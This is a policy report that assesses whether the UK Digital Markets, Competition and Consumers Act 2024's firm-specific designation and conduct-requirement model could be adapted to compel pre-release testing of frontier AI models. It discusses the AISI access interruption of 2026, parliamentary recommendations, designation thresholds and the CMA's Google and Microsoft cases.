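# Firm-specific conduct requirements under the UK's Digital Markets Act as a model for frontier AI testing

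## What the Act does, and how the UK tests frontier AI now

Part 1 of the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, write binding rules that apply to only one large technology firm. Under most regulation, Parliament sets a general duty that every firm in a class has to meet. The Act received royal assent in May 2024, and Part 1, which covers digital markets, came into force on 1 January 2025.

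The Act as it stands gives no one the power to order a safety test of an AI model. It is relevant to AI policy because a new statute could copy its design. UK law does not currently require any developer to submit a model for testing. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has few enough developers that a regulator could plausibly write separate rules for each.

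### How the digital markets regime works

The CMA can write a rule for a firm only after designating it as having strategic market status (SMS) in a named digital activity, such as general internet search. Before designating a firm, the CMA must investigate and consult on its proposed decision. The legal test is based on market power and does not include danger to the public. A designation lasts five years. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google for general search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms.

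Designation alone changes little about how a firm treats its customers. To change that, the CMA can impose a conduct requirement, a binding rule that it serves by notice on one designated firm and that governs the firm's behaviour in the designated activity. Each requirement must belong to one of the permitted types listed in section 20 of the Act. The CMA must consult before imposing a requirement and keep it under review afterwards, and it can revoke one that no longer serves its purpose. It can do all this without going back to Parliament, which is much of the model's appeal for a technology that changes every few months.

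If the CMA suspects a breach, it can open a conduct investigation, make an enforcement order (or an interim one during the investigation) and impose a financial penalty. It can also accept a commitment, which is a promise the firm offers about its future behaviour. Section 36 gives some commitments a statutory basis. The CMA can also accept promises outside that section, but any legal force they have must come from another provision. In practice, the CMA prefers to work out rules and fixes with the firm and affected businesses before making formal orders, or instead of making them. This participative approach has shaped what the regime has produced so far, including the first requirements on Google.

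Chapter 6 of the Act also gives the CMA powers to find out what a firm is doing. It can require information, obtain access, interview people and get reports from "skilled persons", meaning outside experts. A designated firm must have a nominated officer responsible for compliance, and the Act provides for compliance reports. The UK's arrangements for AI models have no counterpart to any of these powers.

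The permitted types of conduct requirement concern how a powerful firm deals with its users and with other businesses, so they would not cover a rule about testing a model for dangerous capabilities. A new AI statute would have to create such a rule. In this report, a "testing requirement" means a legal obligation, so far hypothetical, on one named developer to have its models tested in a specified way.

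### Testing by consent

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models in the UK. The government founded it in 2023 as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers give AISI access to a model before they release it, and its staff assess what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. AISI is well funded by the standards of such bodies. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV) puts the budget of the American equivalent at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

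*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an opinion piece largely friendly to AISI, credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through evaluations before release. Several other national institutes now use Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software. But the piece also says that AISI has no power to compel a company to share a model, that it relies on goodwill, and that only legislation would change that.

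Other regulators do not fill this gap. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses of Parliament, looked at the question in September 2026. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that UK laws that could apply to AI mostly take effect when a system is deployed, and that they fall on the organisation using the system, not its designer. No regulator can test a system before release, or stop the release if the risk looks unacceptable.

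So all pre-release testing in the UK depends on voluntary agreements between AISI and a few companies, most of them American. This arrangement worked tolerably well for nearly three years.

### The interruption of autumn 2026

The first sign of trouble came in September 2026, when AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, the letter said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that de Zoete also said AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models in the world and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. This evidence alone shows a gap in access to only one model from one company.

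Politico reported more broadly on 24 September that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters. Mint reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes the US official as saying that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". An unnamed British official then confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

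The British government did not publicly confirm any of it. It said in a statement that AISI "continues to work closely with" the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, which could be true under almost any arrangement.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". This is the firmest official statement on the matter, but it establishes less than the headlines suggested. Gemini 4 Argon is Google's model, and Google was not one of the companies in the reported request. The Indian Express notes that the announcement did not specify all the models under test, and that ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan's statement did not say whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

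ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* was more explicit, reporting that AISI once again had access to major US models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. They appear to have counted from Politico's story to 11 October, the day before the minister spoke. Nobody has published the dates on which AISI lost or regained access to particular models, so the figure is best treated as the length of the news story and only a rough estimate of the gap in testing.

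When asked how durable the restored access was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". That seems a fair description of the weakness. If the reports are accurate, the companies and AISI had not fallen out, and a request from a government that was not party to their agreements was enough to interrupt access.

A legal power to demand access might have helped, because a company with a statutory duty to the UK has a stronger reason to refuse an informal request from the US government than one with only a voluntary agreement. But the companies would still be American, and if they had to refuse one of the two governments, they might refuse the UK. They could also keep the model out of the UK altogether. A testing law would have to deal with both possibilities, however Parliament drafted the duties.

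### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The day after Narayan's announcement, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence on AI safety. It published its conclusions in *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689) on 18 November 2026. The opening session, described in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), began with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explaining why they had left over safety. Current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, followed by AISI and senior officials.

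The Committee found ten gaps in the UK's framework, and two of them bear directly on testing. One is the lack of any statutory power to get access to a model. AISI "is not a regulator", in the Committee's words, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Even if AISI had full access and its tests found serious safety problems, it could not make the developer address them.

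The other gap is in independent verification. According to a summary of the evidence by SCL, an association for technology lawyers, developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the companies apply different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own system has met them. Outside evaluators are not guaranteed the access they would need to check.

To close these gaps, the Committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to SCL, the regulator could require developers to have their safety claims checked externally, and could order a pause in high-risk training or testing. It could also delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a running service if nobody can control its risks. Ministers, answerable to Parliament, would decide how much risk is acceptable. AISI would supply the technical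 evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result.

The case for two bodies is reasonably strong. AISI's access and recruitment have both depended on engineers liking to work with it, and the Committee wants to protect both. An inspector with the power to block a launch would be less welcome. The drawback is that the people who understand the tests would work for a different body from the people who can act on the results, so legislation would need to set out what the two bodies share.

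On how to write the duties, the Committee is harder to pin down. It lists five approaches, which it thinks may all be necessary together:

- targeted legislation and regulation against known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies
- criminal offences for misusing models to do harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

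The first of these could take almost any form. The second is a uniform duty, meaning that statute imposes the same obligation on every firm above a threshold. The Committee also says that regulation will have to become more flexible to keep pace with the technology, which is the usual argument for letting a regulator write and revise the detailed rules. SCL reports a recommendation that developers of "designated high-risk systems" should have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access, with reassessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially. The 2024 Act also uses designation, but under it the CMA designates firms rather than systems. The report's summary does not mention the Act, either among the ten gaps or among the five approaches.

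The Joint Committee on Human Rights had been clearer two months earlier. It called for a single AI regulator and a Bill that sorts AI systems into levels of risk. The scheme would be uniform, with heavier obligations at the higher levels.

### What ministers have said they will do

The government has not taken up either committee's Bill. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo, public policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

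On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of MPs who chair the other select committees. He read aloud parts of a letter that AISI's two directors had just sent him, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the directors were highly uncertain but believed AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham set out four guardrails on which he wants international agreement: humans should stay in control of AI systems; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks; and the technology should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

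The third of those is close to the Committee's gap on verification, but the means differ. According to ITPro's October report and 10 Downing Street's later release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, domestic law-making has centred on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That Bill tightens rules for essential services, brings data centres and managed IT providers into scope and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. It protects the targets of attacks, and nothing in the government's description of it would give testers access to a model. 10 Downing Street asks frontier developers to be transparent and offers them AISI's expertise in evaluating their models. There is also another £500 million, shared between testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services, and a new Cabinet committee on AI chaired by the Prime Minister.

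Burnham's larger hope is that G20 leaders will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when the UK hosts their summit in November 2027. He told MPs that waiting until then to respond would be too late, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico. The Week's 2 December round-up, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, found new advice to the public (the minister suggested opening a second bank account) and much discussion of Britain as a diplomatic broker, but no announcement of a frontier AI bill. By convention the government answers a select committee within two months, so a formal reply to HC 689 should come by mid-January 2027.

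If ministers decide to legislate, Parliament could write uniform duties for every covered developer, or it could copy the 2024 Act and let a regulator write testing requirements for each developer. A two-layer regime would combine them, with common statutory duties for all covered firms and added conditions for particular ones. Which of these would get frontier models tested properly, now and as the models change?

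## Choosing which firms are covered

The CMA's *Summary of digital markets competition regime guidance* calls designation the "gateway into the regime". A testing law with the same structure would be only as effective as its rules for designating firms.

### From a digital activity to a designation

The test in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 starts with a digital activity, which can be a service that a firm provides over the internet, a piece of digital content, or anything the firm does for the purposes of either. The CMA can treat several activities as one if they serve similar purposes or work in combination. According to *Time to get digital*, a guide to the regime by the law firm Macfarlanes, this lets the CMA cover a whole digital "ecosystem" where it could not clearly trace the harm to one part. Selling access to a chatbot would clearly count as a digital activity.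 Training the model behind it probably would too, as work done for the purposes of the service. A model that a developer uses only in-house is harder to fit within the definition.

The activity must have a link to the UK. It meets this test if it has a significant number of UK users, if the firm carries on business in the UK in relation to it, or if it has an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade" in the UK.

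The firm must then have "substantial and entrenched market power" in the activity. The CMA looks at least five years ahead and considers what would foreseeably happen without designation. It need not formally define a market, and Macfarlanes notes that the concept is separate from "dominance" in ordinary competition law. Another law firm, RPC, summarised the draft guidance in *New CMA Guidance on the Digital Markets Regime published for consultation*. Under that draft, the CMA would consider what alternatives exist and whether rivals could enter or expand. Evidence of substantial power today would generally support a finding that the power is entrenched.

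The firm also needs a "position of strategic significance", and any one of four things will do:

- significant size or scale in the activity
- a significant number of other businesses that use the activity in their own work
- a position that would let the firm extend its market power into other activities
- the ability to determine or substantially influence how other businesses behave

Finally, the firm, or its group if it has one, must have turnover above £25 billion worldwide or above £1 billion in the UK. Under the 2024 Act, the CMA uses the most recent 12 months for which it can estimate turnover, or the 12 months before that if the figure was higher, so one bad year does not exempt a firm. Turnover from all of the group's activities counts, including those unrelated to the one under investigation. The Secretary of State can change either threshold by regulations, with Parliament's approval.

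The procedure is fairly quick for competition law. If the CMA has reasonable grounds, it opens an investigation and publishes a notice of its purpose and scope. It then has nine months to consult the public and decide, and it can consult on the first conduct requirements at the same time. It can extend the deadline once by up to three months for "special reasons", and for longer if someone delays the work by ignoring a formal demand for information.

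If the CMA misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided not to designate the firm. An earlier refusal does not bar a later investigation, but the CMA would have to repeat the whole process.

Under the 2024 Act, the CMA can review a designation at any point during its five-year term and must begin a review at least nine months before the term ends. The CMA has nine months to complete a review, and if it misses that deadline, the firm's designation ends.

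### Seven developers put to the test

Of the seven developers below, the CMA has ruled only on Google. The other entries are estimates of how the test would come out.

| Developer | Turnover condition | Substantial and entrenched market power |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Met | Yes in search; no finding on AI models |
| Meta | Met, through advertising | Arguable in social media, doubtful in AI models |
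| OpenAI | Not met in January 2025; now depends on booked turnover | Arguable for consumer chatbots |
| Anthropic | Not met in January 2025; now depends on booked turnover | Doubtful |
| xAI | Depends on the rest of its group | Unlikely |
| Mistral | Not met | No |
| DeepSeek | Probably not met; it publishes no accounts | No |

The CMA has already found that Google meets the turnover condition, since it could not lawfully have designated the company otherwise. Meta's advertising revenue is several times the worldwide threshold. xAI is in the same group as SpaceX, so revenue from rockets and satellite broadband would count towards its turnover.

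OpenAI and Anthropic are the difficult cases. When Part 1 came into force in January 2025, neither was close to either threshold, although both were already building some of the most capable models in the world. Both have grown very fast since then. The Act uses turnover, which is what a company earned over 12 months, but young technology companies, and the unnamed sources who talk to reporters about them, tend to quote an annualised run rate, which is the latest month's income multiplied by 12. When a company is growing fast, its run rate is higher than its turnover.

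A hypothetical developer whose monthly revenue rises evenly from £1 billion to £3 billion over a year would have a run rate of £36 billion by the twelfth month, well over the £25 billion threshold. Its turnover for the year would be only £24 billion, so it would not meet the condition. If growth continued at the same pace, its turnover over the previous 12 months would first pass £25 billion in the thirteenth month, about six months after its run rate did. A press report that OpenAI or Anthropic has crossed £25 billion on a run rate, even if true, would therefore not settle whether the company meets the condition, and the CMA would want the monthly accounts.

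Such a company might meet the UK threshold sooner. One billion pounds is 4% of £25 billion, so a developer that makes more than 4% of its sales in the UK reaches £1 billion in UK sales before it reaches £25 billion worldwide.

Market power is the bigger obstacle. Among the specialist developers, OpenAI is perhaps the most likely to meet this condition, because so many people use ChatGPT. But the CMA would have to conclude that OpenAI's position was likely to last for years, even though customers can switch easily and several rivals have comparable models. Anthropic, with many business customers, might meet the condition on strategic significance but not the one on market power. When the regime began, Macfarlanes expected in *A new regime to regulate digital markets in the UK* (2025) that enforcement would focus on Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon, none of which is a specialist AI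 developer.

The CMA designated Google because of its hold on search rather than its work on frontier AI. Taylor Wessing's *The CMA is ramping up on DMCCA* (2025) reports that the decision left the Gemini assistant out of scope, subject to review. Apple is also designated, though few people would call it a frontier AI developer.

The Act was written to address a problem other than dangerous capability, so none of this is a fault in it. Its Explanatory Notes describe the problem behind Part 1 of the 2024 Act as the market power of a small number of businesses, which the government thought was holding back innovation and growth. Dangerous capability can be widespread even where market power is low. If five equally strong developers each had a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, competition between them might leave none with substantial market power, but all five models would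 still be dangerous.

A model can also endanger the UK before it has any users or revenue there. Anthropic had not released Mythos 5.1 to anyone outside the United States when AISI's director complained of having no access to it, yet someone could use a model like that to attack a British hospital. An AI statute would need a UK link that covers harm to people and infrastructure as well as effects on trade.

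### Four other ways to draw the line

**Training compute**, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual candidate, and the EU and several US states already use it. Its great advantage is that a regulator can estimate it early. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can track the resources companies need to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Scaling laws then give a rough prediction of how capable the model will be, so a regulator could anticipate a frontier model before it is finished. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls such thresholds imperfect but among the best options currently available for identifying models that need a closer look.

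The link between training compute and capability has since weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and performs better when given more computing power for that reasoning. A training compute threshold doesn't count the computing power used at that stage. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Caputo similarly sees increasing evidence that the era of pretraining is ending, with serious consequences for rules that assume it will continue.

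Someone also has to decide which operations count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a run that crashed, or abandon an experiment that led nowhere. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out repeated computation and discarded branches would let developers game the system by hiding much of the development process. It also supports counting the large "teacher" model when a developer uses one to train a smaller model (distillation). Stricter accounting closes loopholes but gives the regulator more to audit.

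A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time, because computing gets cheaper and more ordinary models cross the line. Companies have good reason to economise on compute even without a regulator measuring it, because it costs them money, as Ball had already argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the best remaining argument for the measure, which is that it is the best tool for reducing the burden of regulation. Compute is still useful for excluding thousands of small developers who plainly pose no frontier risk, but it is much less reliable for deciding which developers should be covered.

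**Measured capability** is the criterion closest to the purpose of a testing law. A regulator could cover any developer whose model gives real help with a biological weapon or can break into a well-defended network unaided. But this is circular, because someone has to test the model to find out whether its developer comes under the law that requires testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this criterion would also give developers a perverse incentive to avoid investigating. A developer would not have to report a dangerous capability it never looked for. Less blatantly, it could test the model without the tools a capable attacker would give it.

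Researchers also disagree about which properties matter and how to measure them. A test that separates the best models from the rest this year may not do so next year.

The 2024 Act suggests a partial solution to this circularity. The CMA can demand information from a firm during an SMS investigation, before designating it. An AI regulator with a similar power to demand access to models could test a firm's models first and designate the firm afterwards. It would still need a reason to open the investigation, so capability works better as a second criterion than as the only one.

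Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using **research spending**. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a statute could instead count only spending on compute. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would almost certainly exceed $1 billion, while Mistral and DeepSeek might not. This test matches the group of frontier developers much better than the CMA's turnover test does, and a regulator could check most of the spending from accounts and contracts.

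A company could try to split its research among several subsidiaries so that none reached the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to disregard such structures, and that with so few companies at the frontier an attempt would be obvious. The 2024 Act already combines the turnover of companies in the same group. But it defines a group as a parent company and its subsidiaries, so two companies owned by the same individual, with no parent company, would not count. An AI statute should therefore define control more widely. The statute would also have to specify whether building a product on top of a model counts as research.

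A spending test should go out of date more slowly than a compute test, because the list of big spenders changes less often than the technology does. But it would miss a firm that reached the frontier cheaply. *Beyond the threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that clever design can achieve similar capabilities at a fraction of the cost. The post is a weak source for the exact saving, but even a modest saving would be a problem for both tests.

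**A ministerial list** would be the simplest option. Parliament would set broad criteria and the Secretary of State would name the companies in regulations. No developer could escape by rearranging its accounts, and a minister could add a name in weeks if the Act allowed it. But someone would have to keep the list current, and a busy minister might leave a company on or off it for years.

If ministers named the covered firms in regulations, the companies and their governments would lobby them. The White House has reportedly already asked two American developers to keep new models from British testers. Adding an American company to the list would become a diplomatic matter, and ministers could come under pressure to remove one as a concession in a trade negotiation. Regulations that single out particular private interests can also face a slower "hybrid" procedure in the House of Lords unless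 the parent Act disapplies it. An independent regulator applying published criteria would be better placed to resist pressure, with ministers perhaps keeping a reserve power for emergencies.

### Regulating the developer or the model

A law could use any of these measures to cover either a company or a single model. The House of Commons committee leaned towards covering models when it recommended duties for developers of "designated high-risk systems". Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for covering companies. Under their proposal, some characteristic of the company would trigger the law, and most of the rules would then apply to what the company does.

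Part of their reasoning is that a law that applies to each new model has to define "new model". This is difficult because developers fine-tune existing models, combine them, and add software that lets them use tools. If every small change counts as a new model, the law becomes unworkable, but a looser definition could miss a change that makes the system far more dangerous. A law that covers the company doesn't need this definition. It can require regular reports on any major new capability the company has found, plus an extra report before any decision likely to increase the risk substantially, whatever the company calls the product.

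The other part concerns dangers that no test of a model would find. A developer might guard an important algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly scrap an internal safeguard. Many small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model, even though each would fall below a compute threshold.

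Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast the regulation of drugs with that of banks. What a drug maker does after a medicine leaves the factory does not usually make it riskier, so regulators can approve medicines product by product. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, since a developer goes on changing and monitoring its systems after release. This is persuasive, but particular models still need testing, just as bank supervisors still look at a bank's loans.

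The stronger objection is that Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover too few developers, which they call "perhaps more concerning" than evasion. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, developers well behind the frontier could produce models that help terrorists, and a law aimed at the biggest spenders would miss them. They accept this and admit they have no very good answer for the rest of the industry. But they argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks, so a law covering them would still be necessary, even if no longer sufficient. Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly respond that a model's properties at least give a regulator some way to find a dangerous model from a small company. Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow for a mixed trigger, under which training one very large model would bring the whole company under the law.

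Deciding which companies to cover also doesn't settle who writes their rules. An article in Lawfare proposes a self-regulatory organisation for AI in the United States, which would bind every frontier developer to its rules and be supervised by a government agency. The article acknowledges the two main criticisms, that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling, and argues that careful design can guard against both. A body run by its members would also have an interest in which companies were covered, although neither criticism is an objection to regulating chosen companies.

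The 2024 Act falls between the two approaches. The CMA designates a firm only for a particular activity, and the conduct requirements it imposes must concern that activity. An AI statute could keep this structure and define the activity broadly, for example as "developing, storing and using frontier models". That would cover security, internal use and the handling of algorithms without making the regulator responsible for everything Google does. It would also let the regulator order tests of a specific model that gave it reason for concern.

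### When a new company reaches the frontier

Suppose a little-known company releases a model in March that matches the best in the world, and a regulator working to the CMA's timetable opens an investigation at the beginning of April. The regulator has until the end of December to designate the company, or the end of the following March if it extends the deadline. Before designation, it can demand information but cannot impose a rule. The company could release two or three more models in the meantime.

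Nine months is a maximum, so a regulator could finish sooner, but it would still have to collect evidence, publish a proposal and consult on it. The CMA's first case was Google, which it had been widely expected to designate. It did so in October 2025, but according to the CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*, it imposed three conduct requirements on Google's search business only in June 2026. The first binding rules therefore came 17 months after the regime began.

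A new company that gained its market position only recently would not meet the CMA's test, because nobody could show that the position was entrenched. The test also requires a five-year forecast, which is hard to make in a field that changes as fast as AI. Five years before Part 1 of the Act came into force, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-3.

Automatic designation would remove the wait. The statute would set a threshold, and a company that crossed it, or expected to, would have to tell the regulator and comply from that day. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording on planned spending would work well here, because a company usually decides to spend $1 billion some time before it has a model. Automatic designation only works with a threshold that a company can apply to itself, such as spending or compute. It would therefore miss a company that built a frontier model with little of either, which is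 the kind most likely to surprise a regulator.

Provisional designation could cover that company. A regulator with reasonable grounds to think that a developer had reached the frontier could immediately designate it for perhaps six months while it investigated. The evidence could be a published test result, a warning from AISI or a whistleblower's report. The regulator would sometimes be wrong, and a small company would then lose time and money on a test it should not have faced. The provisional duties should therefore be limited to giving testers access, answering their questions, and telling the regulator before releasing anything more capable. The regulator could impose the full set of tailored rules if it confirmed the designation after investigating.

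The two would work better together, with automatic designation for the known large developers and provisional designation for unexpected ones. Parliament would also have to reverse the Act's rule that frees a firm when the regulator misses its deadline. That rule is reasonable in a competition case, where delay mostly costs rivals and customers money, but in a safety case it would leave a possibly dangerous model untested because the regulator was slow or underfunded. The provisional duties could instead continue until the regulator reached a decision, and the company could ask a tribunal to lift them if the decision took too long.

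## What the Google and Apple designations show about fast-changing products

The CMA designated Google for general search on 10 October 2025, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms on 22 October. It has designated no one since. In each case it had to write a legal description of products that might change a lot before the five-year designation ended. An AI regulator would have the same problem, probably more severely.

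The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) states that designation is not a finding of wrongdoing and that Parliament separated the decision to designate from any later decision to impose rules. An AI statute could usefully copy this approach. Developers would have less reason to fight designation if it meant only that their models were capable enough to need testing.

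### The evidence on Google search

The CMA opened the search case on 14 January 2025 and published a proposed decision on 24 June. The CMA's timetable in *Google's general search and search advertising services* gives 13 October as the statutory deadline, and the final decision came three days earlier. The CMA obtained about 500 of Google's internal documents and collected information from more than 80 other market participants. It also commissioned a consumer survey and separate interviews with people who use AI assistants. Fifty third parties answered its opening invitation to comment, and it received 34 written responses to the proposed decision, including Google's.

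The main findings were clear-cut. Google handled more than 90% of general search queries in the UK. Microsoft's Bing, the largest traditional rival, had less than 5% of queries and less than 5% of search advertising. No traditional rival had grown materially relative to Google for at least 15 years. More than 200,000 UK firms together spent over £10 billion on Google search advertising in a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 2024 revenue of about 11 times the worldwide turnover threshold.

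AI assistants were the one serious reason to doubt that this would last. The CMA found that ChatGPT received between 1 and 2 billion queries in the UK in June 2025 (it published ranges to protect commercial secrets). Google Search received between 5 and 10 queries a day for every person in the country, or roughly 10 to 20 billion a month. The CMA put the combined queries to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Meta AI and Gemini at between 5% and 10% of Google Search's volume.

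That total includes requests to write a poem or fix some code, which do not compete with a search engine. For its headline share, the CMA therefore counted only "grounded" AI queries, where the assistant uses a search engine before answering. This method probably misses some competition, because a person who gets a good answer from what ChatGPT learned in training may never go on to search. But even in the broader count, the assistants had no more than a tenth of Google's volume, so the choice of method made little difference to the result.

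Google also argued that "substantial" market power had to be at least as strong as "dominance" in ordinary competition law, but the CMA applied the Act's separate test.

### Which AI products counted as search

The CMA first described general search as a service that searches the web and returns information. Google pointed out that it also uses licensed data, feeds from publishers, users' reviews and its own observations of the physical world. The CMA accepted this and changed its description to a service that searches the web, can draw on other sources, and returns information on any subject. It grouped general search with search advertising and then sorted Google's products.

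| Google product | In the designated activity? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews (generated summaries above the results) | Yes | Part of the results page |
| AI Mode (a tab that gives AI answers) | Yes | Built into Google Search |
| Gemini assistant | No, for now | Uses search as one input among many; few people search with it |
| Discover (a personalised feed) | Yes | Can draw on the whole search index |
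| Google News, the separate product | No | Returns only news sources |
| Search boxes for other companies' websites | Only when set to search the whole web | Otherwise not a general search service |

Google agreed that AI Overviews and AI Mode both belonged to Search, and no respondent argued for leaving them out of the designation. Google announced AI Mode in March 2025, seven weeks after the investigation opened, and launched it in the UK on 28 July, a month after the CMA had listed it in the proposed decision. A description of what the service does could cover AI Mode, which a list of products written in January would have missed.

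Gemini was harder to classify, and the CMA changed its mind. When it opened the case, the CMA proposed to include Gemini whenever the assistant used Google's search infrastructure. Google then explained that, for a minority of prompts, Gemini writes a search query and sends it to Google Search, which returns a ranked set of results. The model combines those results with other material and generates a new answer. On this account, Gemini uses Google Search, and the CMA decided that this was not enough to make it part of the service.

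The CMA accepted that Gemini was at least an "access point" to search. Its staff had taken screenshots showing a Google Search icon while Gemini worked and a "More" button that led to Google's ordinary results page. But Google's Chrome browser is also an access point, and the CMA had not listed it either.

The evidence on how people used AI assistants was mixed. In the survey, between 5% and 9% of all consumers used them frequently or most often for simple searches, such as finding a product to buy or a particular website. The interviews suggested that people who use assistants expect to use them more, and that they don't always separate searching from writing. For example, someone might ask for a CV template and then for help filling it in. All the interviewees who used assistants still used ordinary search engines, sometimes to check what the assistant had told them. Gemini received less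 than 1% as many queries as Google Search.

Nine respondents to the proposed decision wanted Gemini included, among them the Guardian Media Group and several other publishers' groups, while four agreed with leaving it out. The best criticism came from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, which said that Google could easily change several of the features the CMA had relied on, such as Gemini's separate branding, if it had an incentive to do so. The CMA replied that no single feature had decided the matter. That is fair, but a developer would have the same opportunity under an AI statute if the regulator described models by their brand names or by how the company sold them.

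Google asked the CMA to narrow its description of the designated service to one whose "primary purpose" is to search the web, and the CMA refused. Under that wording, Gemini might have stayed outside the designation indefinitely, however many people came to search with it, because it has so many other uses. A frontier model is general-purpose almost by definition, so an AI regulator should be wary of the same request.

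Whether Google's website search boxes fall within the designation depends on how they are set up. GOV.UK, the UK government's website, uses one to search its own pages, which the designation doesn't cover, but the same search box would be covered if a publisher set it to search the whole web. For an AI model, the equivalent settings would be whether its safeguards are on and which tools it can use. A legal notice about testing would have to specify these settings, or developers could submit the safest version for testing and keep a more dangerous one for their own staff.

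### Microsoft and Copilot

The CMA's next case, on Microsoft, concerns business customers more than consumers. According to Market Business News' *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*, the CMA opened the case on 14 May 2026. On 16 October it proposed to designate Microsoft for its "business software ecosystem". The consultation has closed, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the statutory deadline for a final decision. If designated, Microsoft would be the third company in the regime.

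The proposed Microsoft designation covers five activities: PC operating systems, productivity software such as Word and Excel, security software, server operating systems and databases. The CMA counts over a million organisations and around 20 million monthly users in the UK. It found that Microsoft was strong in all five activities and that customers faced barriers to switching. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) notes that the CMA described the activities broadly, by what the products do, and that the case is unusually broad.

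The CMA lists Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, among the company's business software, next to Word and Outlook, although AI assistants are not one of the five activities. If the CMA designates Microsoft, it plans to examine whether customers can freely choose their AI tools and whether rival providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms. Microsoft rejects the CMA's view. Its spokesperson, quoted in The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*, said all its products, including Copilot, were open and worked alongside competing services.

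Cloud computing is also outside the five activities. Macfarlanes reports that the CMA proposes to treat it as an "adjacent activity", a neighbouring business where Microsoft could use its power in software to distort competition. This would let the CMA act on the terms on which customers run Microsoft's software on rival clouds without first designating Microsoft for cloud services.

In the search and Microsoft cases, the CMA appears to treat an AI product according to where it is offered. AI Overviews appears on the search results page, and Copilot is increasingly part of office software, so the CMA treats each as part of the older product. Google offers the Gemini assistant through a separate app, so it falls outside the search designation. This approach makes sense in competition law, which is concerned with the choices available to customers.

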